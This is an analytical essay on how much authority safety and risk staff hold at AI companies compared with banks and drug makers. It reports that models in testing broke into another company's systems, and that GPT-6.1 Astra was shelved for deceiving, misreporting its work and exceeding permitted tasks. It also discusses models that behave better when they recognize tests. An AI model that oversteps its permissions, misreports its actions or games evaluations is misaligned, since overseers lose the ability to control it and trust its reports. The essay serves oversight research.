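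The case of Bank E suggests that risk staff can be close to bankers and still be firm with them. Its chief credit officer never held a short meeting with a banker who wanted a loan, because he was studying how the banker thought. He wanted to know when enthusiasm for a deal, or the reward for closing it, would lead someone to exaggerate. He could safely be friendly, though, because the bank could not make the loan without his department's approval. The bankers needed his goodwill more than he needed theirs, which is the reverse of an embedded specialist's usual position.

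A company without such a rule could have one specialist help the lending team design its loan and another, who had never worked with the team, judge the result. Arena and colleagues cite research by Kaplan and Mikes on risk departments in which different groups do compliance work and business-facing work. But they doubt that the roles coexist easily, because senior risk staff in their own two cases tended to specialize in one kind of task to secure their place in the organization. That is a reason to assign the roles to different people from the start. The reviewer would still depend on the specialist working with the lending team for early news, and the specialist would have to pass it on even when the team asked him to wait.

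### Whether influence reduced harm

These researchers mostly measure influence by what people told them. In the study of fifteen banks, Mikes ranked CROs largely by their own reports of how involved they were in strategy. CROs can overstate their involvement, and at HBOS the chief executive and the risk director gave conflicting accounts of her department's role. Mikes also conducted or took part in most of the bank studies discussed here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

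Crawford and Nilsson (2018) noted that critics who doubted whether risk management contributes anything beyond regulatory compliance had lacked detailed case studies of how far it influences decisions. There is even less evidence about harm. The study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin linked chief risk officers to riskier derivatives, which suggests that their influence can also increase risk.

Bank E seems to have avoided a loss on the sugar company, but this is a single case that the officer chose to tell. To judge his record, a researcher would also need to know which of the borrowers he refused went on to prosper. Berg could estimate the cost of refusals at his bank because he had data on thousands of mortgages. A bank that makes a few enormous loans a year has too little data for such an estimate. Mikes also did not compare losses at banks that relied on judgment with losses at banks that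 relied on measurement.

In her account of Goethebank, the bank's economic capital specialists detected a worsening trend in the insurance division's share portfolio during the European insurance crisis of 2002, but the bank acted only after the losses had appeared in its accounts. The head of the specialists then proposed making economic capital a cornerstone of how the bank judged performance, because it had given earlier warning than the accounting controls. The department that controlled performance reports replied that anyone who had read the existing figures could have learned a lot from them. Goethebank's CROs, who had plenty of influence over what the board discussed, did not support the proposal, and the head of the specialists left the bank.

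## What authority risk functions hold at AI companies

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on releasing a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of specialists advises on that decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one year at a time.

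Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it could greatly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of risk. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI's advisory group reviews the test results and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leaders then decide, and they may accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI specified so that its advisers could not "filibuster" a launch. The group therefore has less authority than a CISO whose company requires a signed risk acceptance before every launch.

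OpenAI's directors have more power. A nonprofit controls the company that sells the models, and in 2025 it needed California's consent to restructure that company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. When deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, observes the company's board meetings but is not a director of the company.

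The committee has used its power. In the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had held up other models, all without pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

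The same critics found no evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a veto gives little real authority to someone whose only information comes from the people seeking approval. By September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines "safety and security," so outsiders can't tell whether the approval right covers a training run.

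In August 2026, OpenAI gave its staff a more direct way to stop training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors what models do during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with a drug batch in quarantine, the work stops until someone shows that it is safe to continue. OpenAI did not explain who decides if the researchers call an alarm false and the safety team disagrees.

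OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear whether the group reviews all of them.

It is harder to find out whom the risk staff report to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, mentions a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness, a chief information security officer and a chief compliance officer, all of whom may propose changes to it. It gives no reporting line for any of them, whereas US federal rules set one for the chief risk officer of a large bank.

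### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether to deploy it. They then had to show their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Read strictly, the requirement for a joint decision let the officer block a release, a power OpenAI's advisers don't have. But Jared Kaplan, the cofounder who took the post in 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer. The Basel Committee asked banks not to let their head of compliance run a business line, and research at an AI company is similar to a business line at a bank.

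The other three companies have published less about who decides.

| Company and policy | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A corporate governance body, such as one of several internal councils | Not stated |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "A leadership team" | Not stated |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not stated, though each main risk is to have an owner | Not stated |

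An engineer could learn from the policies at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI when to object, but not who has to agree to a stop. Meta committed to halting development of a model that reached its highest risk level, and to not releasing a model at the next level down. Google DeepMind extended its reviews to some large-scale internal uses. xAI provided for shutting down a system if running it would make a catastrophe more likely.

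### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required." The staff closest to the problem therefore could have sought a halt but did not.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools in its research systems, then restored this work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

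It is unclear whether a written rule required the two-week pause. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a model called Astra. But OpenAI's September account links the pause to the break-in. The framework also contained no detailed safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI wrote new security requirements while the training was on hold, which Not For Private Gain criticized as improvisation.

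OpenAI presents the pause as a company decision and does not identify who requested or made it. Altman defended it publicly, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept a delay after a public failure, but not that a safety officer could have obtained one beforehand.

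### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The risk function is more visible in OpenAI's second stoppage. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

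OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users. A company that thought little of its safety staff would probably have chosen someone else to announce the loss of a product. But Jain did not make clear who made the decision or whether the product teams resisted it.

Jain also cited a bar rather than either of the framework's two levels. Those levels measure how much severe harm a model could make possible, while the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra concerned whether it followed instructions. The framework treats following instructions as one possible safeguard against severe harm but sets no pass mark for it. The memorandum with California allows the Safety and Security Committee to halt a model in this situation, where the thresholds might permit release. Whether the committee halted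 Astra is not publicly known.

The decision was also cheaper than the training pause might have been. OpenAI could keep selling the model's predecessor.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems without permission. On August 31, 2026, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, and transferred about 150 engineers to help. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic stopped particular tests and training environments, not a whole model.

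Part of this halt affected the risk function itself, because safety staff use evaluations to learn what a model can do and have less evidence for opposing a release without them. The transfer of engineers, by contrast, strengthened the function. TD Bank had kept its monitoring budget flat while its risks grew, whereas Anthropic moved people from other work. A transfer that large probably needed the agreement of top executives, since few managers give up engineers willingly. The public record does not show which department asked for it. The halt followed failures in testing rather than a model reaching a capability threshold.

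InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch, describes another, later delay at Anthropic, which put off the first and largest stage of training for its new models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A risk officer should find that more encouraging than a pause after a scandal, although a company can also have commercial or technical reasons to start training later.

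### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made these stops after rolling back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the change came in February 2026, in a revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

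Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Bouvard and Lee's model supports part of this argument. But managers are most tempted to skip a safeguard when a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic's revised policy drops the promise to pause in that situation. A safety officer who wants a pause then has to persuade the chief executive on the merits, without a rule to cite.

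OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it admits this publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage when it could not know whether other laboratories applied similar standards. OpenAI proposed common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed a set limit, but did not say who would enforce them.

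### Promises to safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team. In October it also disbanded a group that advised on the company's readiness for advanced AI, when the group's head, Miles Brundage, left.

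Leike had lost an internal dispute, so his account is one-sided, but others have since described similar worries. Courthouse News reported that former directors and an employee testified in the trial between Musk and Altman that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. None of this required a change in anyone's formal authority, since a research team loses most of its influence when it has no computers.

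The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts could be partly right if the specialists moved to other departments, and the important question would then be who now sets their priorities and pay.

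### Schuett's proposals

Several years before these events, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggested in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) how AI companies could adopt a more conventional structure, the model that banks use. Research and product teams would be the first line, specialists in areas such as risk management, law and security would be the second, and internal audit would be the third.

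If a product team wanted to release a model that can write software unaided, it would have to identify how customers might misuse the model and add protections. Second-line specialists would question the tests and might ask for harder ones. The auditors would check whether the specialists had enough time and information and whether the board had seen their objections, but would not repeat the tests. Schuett expected this division of work to expose risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee executives.

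Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for the third line. Dangerous abilities can emerge in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them, and a company may be unable to prevent harm once the model is in use. Directors therefore need someone independent of management to tell them whether the company's risk procedures work. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that an audit function might not be enough but thought developers should not skip such an obvious step.

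Both papers propose the structure without testing it at an AI company. Auditors who can't judge a test of a model's hacking skills might leave it to the specialists, as HBOS's auditors did with lending decisions.

### Pressure from outside

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes close to Schuett's design. Companies that sign it agree to assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The executive in charge of support and monitoring should not also run research or product development. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

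OpenAI's public summary of how it complies is far less detailed than the code might suggest. It lists one subsidiary as responsible for California and another for Europe, whose board oversees the risks there. It does not specify which executive owns a risk or who monitors that executive.

California law requires AI companies to keep the promises in their own safety plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars if an investigation upheld the claim. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the law's demands low, because a company mainly has to choose a plan and be honest about following it.

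This gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain points out that the document OpenAI wrote for California omits commitments in its older framework, such as halting further development of Critical models. In the older framework, OpenAI also commits to working with outside evaluators when suitable ones are available, but in the legal document it says only that it "may" seek outside input. Safety staff who cite the stricter, older framework are therefore relying on the document with less legal force.

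Illinois will require audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

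OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for letting outsiders examine its work. On November 16 it signed agreements with four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

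Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much the assessors still depend on the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells the team something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

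## Which tactics would transfer to AI companies

No study has tested whether tactics that worked in drug factories and banks also work at AI companies, so the conclusions here are inferences. Each depends on whether AI companies meet the conditions that helped the tactic succeed elsewhere, and in several respects they don't.

### How AI companies differ

A drug maker can test whether a batch of tablets dissolves within the specified time, but nobody has agreed on a specification for a safe model. Under the framework OpenAI wrote for California and Europe, deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." Honest reviewers can disagree, and someone eager to launch can usually find support for the judgment that allows it.

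Unlike tablets, models may also recognize that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) found evidence that models misbehave less when they do. A good score may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

An AI model can do damage before anyone decides whether to sell it, unlike tablets sitting in a warehouse. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The Hugging Face break-in happened even earlier, during testing.

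Reviewers also have little time to learn from one model before the next arrives. Berg's risk managers could see within two years which mortgages had gone bad, whereas OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "review debt" for what builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation before it has properly assessed the problems of the last. The paper notes that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

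Many safety researchers improve the product as well as check it. Training a model to stay within its instructions, for example, makes it both less dangerous and more useful to customers. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described withholding that model as a normal decision, because the model would not have been good for users. Improving the product gives safety researchers a standing that few compliance officers have, but it is unclear whether they could stop the release of a dangerous model that customers would love.

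Finally, much of the harm from a model may fall on outsiders. Suppose outsiders would bear 90% of the loss in the trading deal that earns 10 million and has a 2% chance of losing 800 million. The company's share of the expected loss falls from 16 million to 1.6 million, so it gains 8.4 million on average, even though the company and outsiders combined lose 6 million. A chief executive who served the shareholders perfectly would approve the deal, so fixing incentives inside the company would not be enough.

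### Verdicts on the nine tactics

| Tactic | What helped it work elsewhere | Inferred verdict for AI companies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release authority | A limit set in advance, a quick test and a batch the company could afford to lose | Works for specific limits, doubtful for a general judgment of safety | Moderate |
| Independent reporting line | Revenue managers could not reward or punish reviewers | Works for people who judge models, less needed for those who build safeguards | Moderate |
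| Board access | Directors with time, information and a willingness to act | Works for a few large decisions | Low |
| Personal accountability | A regulator who could punish a named business executive | Works if a law supports it | Moderate |
| Pay linkage | Reviewers had no share in the upside, and bad decisions showed up soon | Works for reviewers' own pay, doubtful for executives' bonuses | Moderate for reviewers, low for executives |
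| Outside enforcement | Inspectors with access and penalties that blocked sales or growth | Works, but AI companies face little of it so far | High |
| Use of incidents | A visible failure and leaders who felt its cost | Works for gaining powers, doubtful for keeping them | High for gaining, low for keeping |
| Toolmaking | Managers needed the tool and risk staff controlled its design | Works for gaining influence, unknown effect on harm | Moderate |
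| Embedded staff | Regular contact, with a veto held by someone | Works for early warning, fails as the only check | Moderate |

### Authority, reporting lines and the board

Holding a model is even easier than holding a pallet of tablets, because the company can stop anyone from running it. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that would give several people the right to do this. Before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the team must write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

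According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. On paper, this gives the head of safety a power that HBOS's risk director never had. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star."

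A head of safety can use this veto most easily when the company has already written down a limit, such as how often a model may exceed its permissions. Without one, she has to defend a judgment against colleagues who know the model better. She may also depend on AI to read the evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. If an agent summarizes a thousand pages of test results for her, the summary may largely determine her decision, even though she has the formal authority to make it.

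OpenAI has moved away from an independent reporting line. In July 2026 it put its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, who heads research, argued that the merger would let safety engineers influence model development, product design and launch decisions much earlier. He may be right about the engineers who build safeguards, because they need to work closely with the people who train the model. The merger is a greater risk for the staff who decide whether the safeguards are good enough, because a manager with research targets may now set their pay.

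A reporting line also gives a post little authority if the person holding it keeps changing. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned its first head of preparedness in July 2024, and that his successor left the role in 2025. Goryachev (2026) adds that OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic in February 2026, about five months before the team was reportedly ended, though OpenAI denies that it was. Risk directors at HBOS turned over at a similar pace.

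Board access suffers most from the short time between releases. If directors meet once a quarter and the company releases a model every six weeks, roughly half the releases go out with no regular meeting since the previous one. The part-time members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can study only a few decisions closely. An internal audit team like the one Schuett proposed could tell directors which disputes deserve their attention, but he warned that it would add friction and that senior management could capture it.

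### Names, pay and outside enforcement

British banking reform made named executives responsible for particular risks, and AI companies are far from doing this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers and found that only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Nine of the 12 scored 25% or less on this point. The policies scored higher on how to decide whether to proceed, so many describe that decision without clearly assigning responsibility for the risk.

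Naming an accountable person matters most when that person is the executive who wants to launch and a regulator can punish them. If the company names only its safety chief, that person may become a scapegoat, as CISOs fear they will. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any later review to judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, rather than how it turned out. Otherwise, they warn, executives may behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

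Pay may compromise safety reviewers at AI companies more than it compromises compliance officers at banks. Suppose a reviewer earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million in company shares. If her objection delays a model and the share price falls 5% as a result, she loses $150,000, or six months' salary. This gives her a stronger reason to stay quiet than a bank-wide bonus gives a compliance officer, because an AI company's value can depend on a few models. The shares also give her some reason to prevent a disaster, but their price reflects only the part of the damage that the company itself would bear.

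Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The same reasoning applies to the few employees who make the final safety decision. A company could pay them in cash or in a broad stock fund, though it would have to offer enough to keep people who could earn shares elsewhere. Tying executives' bonuses to safety is harder, because executives may argue for years over which results count. OpenAI's September guidelines also include safety in performance reviews, which allows pay to change before a disaster happens.

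The table's most certain verdict is the one on outside enforcement, because outside enforcement strengthened risk functions in several industries and can make a company answer for harm to outsiders. AI companies so far have a weaker form of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with bank supervision. A bank does not control its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to orders and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Embedded evaluators can inspect, warn and publish, but they can't block a company's decisions.

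Outside evaluators can still put some pressure on AI companies by publishing their findings. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, although it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. According to Boise State Public Radio, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. thezvi objected that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. That kind of check is one of the main things an FDA inspector does in a drug factory.

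Governments see a little more. California requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on internally used models. An official who receives summaries in different formats can't easily tell which company is more careful. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. Even if the request fails, it gives a company's lawyers a reason to support the safety staff.

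### Incidents, tools and embedded staff

Incidents have already brought safety staff at AI companies new powers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Glaese said that research teams could not continue their workloads until they met new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI accepted the overhead of the new monitoring, which Constantin (2026) put at about 20% of computing power in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

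These gains may not last. A 20% overhead looks acceptable just after an attack, but a research manager may call it waste after a year without one. The worst-hit American banks did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks after 1998, and Microsoft broke up its central security group twelve years after the company's first big security effort. A safety team could protect its gains by getting the new requirements into a contract or a law while executives still remember the attack.

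AI companies offer unusually good conditions for toolmaking because research teams need test results to improve a model. A safety team that builds good tests can supply information its colleagues would want anyway. OpenAI's *Safety* page introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, in November 2026. If managers come to rely on such a system to see what their agents are doing, it will be hard to remove, and safety staff will be able to stop workloads through a tool everyone uses.

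A test loses much of its value once the training team can optimize for it. The risk staff at Saxon kept control of their tools' design, and a safety team would likewise have to keep some tests away from the people training the model, and notice when the model recognizes that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this recognition and set limits that block a model.

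Embedded staff provide early warning, which matters more when the next release is a month away. But a veto let the credit officer at Bank E be both friendly and firm, and AI companies are less likely to back embedded staff with one.

### Staff who can resign or speak out

Some safety researchers have leverage that few bank compliance officers had. They are hard to replace, which Hickson and colleagues considered a source of power, and journalists listen to them when they leave. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported two resignations within about a month in 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives. David Robinson left OpenAI and criticized its risk culture.

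Employees can also act together without leaving. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies. A company that could replace one signer could hardly replace a tenth of its researchers during a race.

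Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's research leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and cited a "significant breach of trust" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

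Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right. Speaking out also works less well for routine decisions. A researcher can tell a newspaper that a company is reckless, but not each time a team skips a test, and she can resign only once. Staff leverage may therefore help win a formal veto but is a poor substitute for one. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate because the events are recent and neither company has said how the departures affected its decisions.

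### One model release, run like a drug batch

Suppose a company has trained a new model, Heron, that can operate a computer for hours without supervision. The company wants employees to start using it next week and customers to have it in six weeks.

Drug manufacturers write the specification for a batch before they make it. Heron's safety reviewers follow the same practice by setting their limits before anyone sees the results. In 1,000 simulated tasks, Heron may exceed its permissions no more than five times, and it must never get out of its sealed test environment. The limits also specify the exact version of the model and the tools it may use, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a company's servers. This tactic transfers well, although the limit of five is a judgment, and no laboratory test can confirm that it is low enough.

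Heron exceeds its permissions nine times and fails. The training team objects that some tasks were unrealistic and proposes to run the test again. If Heron's true rate is eight in 1,000, it has about a 19% chance of passing any single test of this kind and about a 65% chance of passing at least one of five. The *Barr* decision restricts retesting a drug until it passes, but the equivalent at an AI company can look like ordinary research. The team might reword the instructions, drop the tasks it considers unfair or test five slightly different versions and choose the best.

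The reviewers can make this harder by keeping every result on file and using tasks that the training team has never seen. If the team reruns the test on an unchanged model, the reviewers count all the attempts together. Over 5,000 tasks, the limit would be 25 violations, and a model with Heron's true rate would have less than a 1% chance of passing. A retrained version starts a new count, but earlier failures stay on record, so the reviewers can see whether the team is fixing the model or only retraining it until a version passes by chance.

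Unlike a drug sample, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Suppose Heron recognizes 60% of the tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but exceeds its permissions in 2% of the others. Its measured violation rate would be 0.8%, while its rate in ordinary use would be 2%. The reviewers should therefore also limit how often the model may recognize a test, and discard the result if Heron goes over that limit, as a laboratory discards a contaminated sample.

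Part of the investigation would transfer to AI companies. Reviewers read records of the nine violations. OpenAI's guidelines would have the company store these records in a form nobody can alter. The reviewers find that one training exercise rewarded Heron for finishing tasks even when it skipped asking for permission, so they check other models trained with the same exercise. A factory can often trace a fault to a broken mixer, but a model's behavior may have no single identifiable cause. If the reviewers can't find one, the hold should continue, because otherwise a team could get its model released by failing to explain its behavior.

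Meanwhile employees are waiting to use Heron, which has just failed a test of whether it stays within its permissions. If the hold applied only to the public release, they could run it for six weeks with access to the company's code, so the hold has to come before internal use. Even the investigators should run Heron only in a sealed environment because, unlike a chemist studying a rejected batch, they have to use the model to study it. The training run needs an earlier check, since Heron could cause harm before it is finished.

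AI companies have only recently begun to apply controls as early as internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use "appears absent." California, New York and the EU's code of practice now call for companies to plan for the risks of internal use, and OpenAI requires a safety review before employees use a model. But OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and its framework for California and Europe covers internal use only in some cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes proposals to borrow rules from fields where danger begins long before a product is sold, such as work with pathogens and research on nuclear reactors.

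The reviewers reject this version of Heron. The company can retrain it, just as a drug company may reprocess a batch with the quality unit's approval, but the new version must meet every original limit. OpenAI similarly hopes to further train the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra. Heron's developer could also sell a version that can't operate a computer, provided the reviewers have written limits for that product and it meets them.

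But the last step of batch release would not transfer without a new rule. The head of a drug company cannot lawfully sell a failed batch, whereas an AI company's chief executive may be able to accept the risk and release Heron. The company could forbid this in its charter or a contract, or a legislature could forbid it for every company.

### Veto, influence or enforcement

A recent case offers some support for binding release authority. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the July 2026 attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The employees said the company added no protections. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. If the account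 is correct, the employees knew about the problem and told top executives, but lacked the authority to stop the tests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to name someone who can stop a system, not just recommend a delay. thezvi would spread that power more widely, with veto points at several levels, including the board and technical staff, so that they don't all sit with one layer of management. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes that four groups sign off on risky decisions and argues that this rule would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could only advise.

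Giving more people a veto catches more dangerous models but also blocks more sound ones. If four reviewers each independently catch half of the dangerous models and wrongly block one sound model in ten, together they catch 94% of the dangerous models and block 34% of the sound ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests limiting the harm from mistaken blocks by letting any worried staff member trigger a short halt and requiring approval from increasingly senior people for longer ones. The proposal is for a government-backed project, but a company could adopt the same rule.

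The main evidence against relying on a veto is Credit Suisse, where risk staff had hard limits but repeatedly gave way. Berg's evidence supports vetoes on routine decisions. AI companies make few releases but run thousands of tests and training jobs, so a veto on those tests and jobs has better support than a single veto at launch.

People who prefer influence to a veto argue that a veto is premature while nobody agrees how to measure danger. A safety team that blocks models on disputed evidence could lose, as Fraser Bank's first capital team did, and researchers might stop telling it about problems. Chen's case for merging safety with research also supports this position.

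This argument better explains how to get heard than how to prevent harm. The field studies that support it mostly measured influence by what people reported, and the two OpenAI employees were close enough to the tests to see the problem. Influence and authority can also support each other. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), people who worked on responsible AI wanted a veto at many levels, from individual employees to the board. Many workshop groups also found that organizational supports work best together. A safety team could start with a veto in cases that few people dispute, such as a model escaping its test environment, and use its tools to build agreement on the rest.

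The case for outside enforcement is that companies can go back on their own commitments. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and OpenAI dissolved the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. In the drug industry, quality units gained lasting power only after the FDA could inspect factories and stop their sales.

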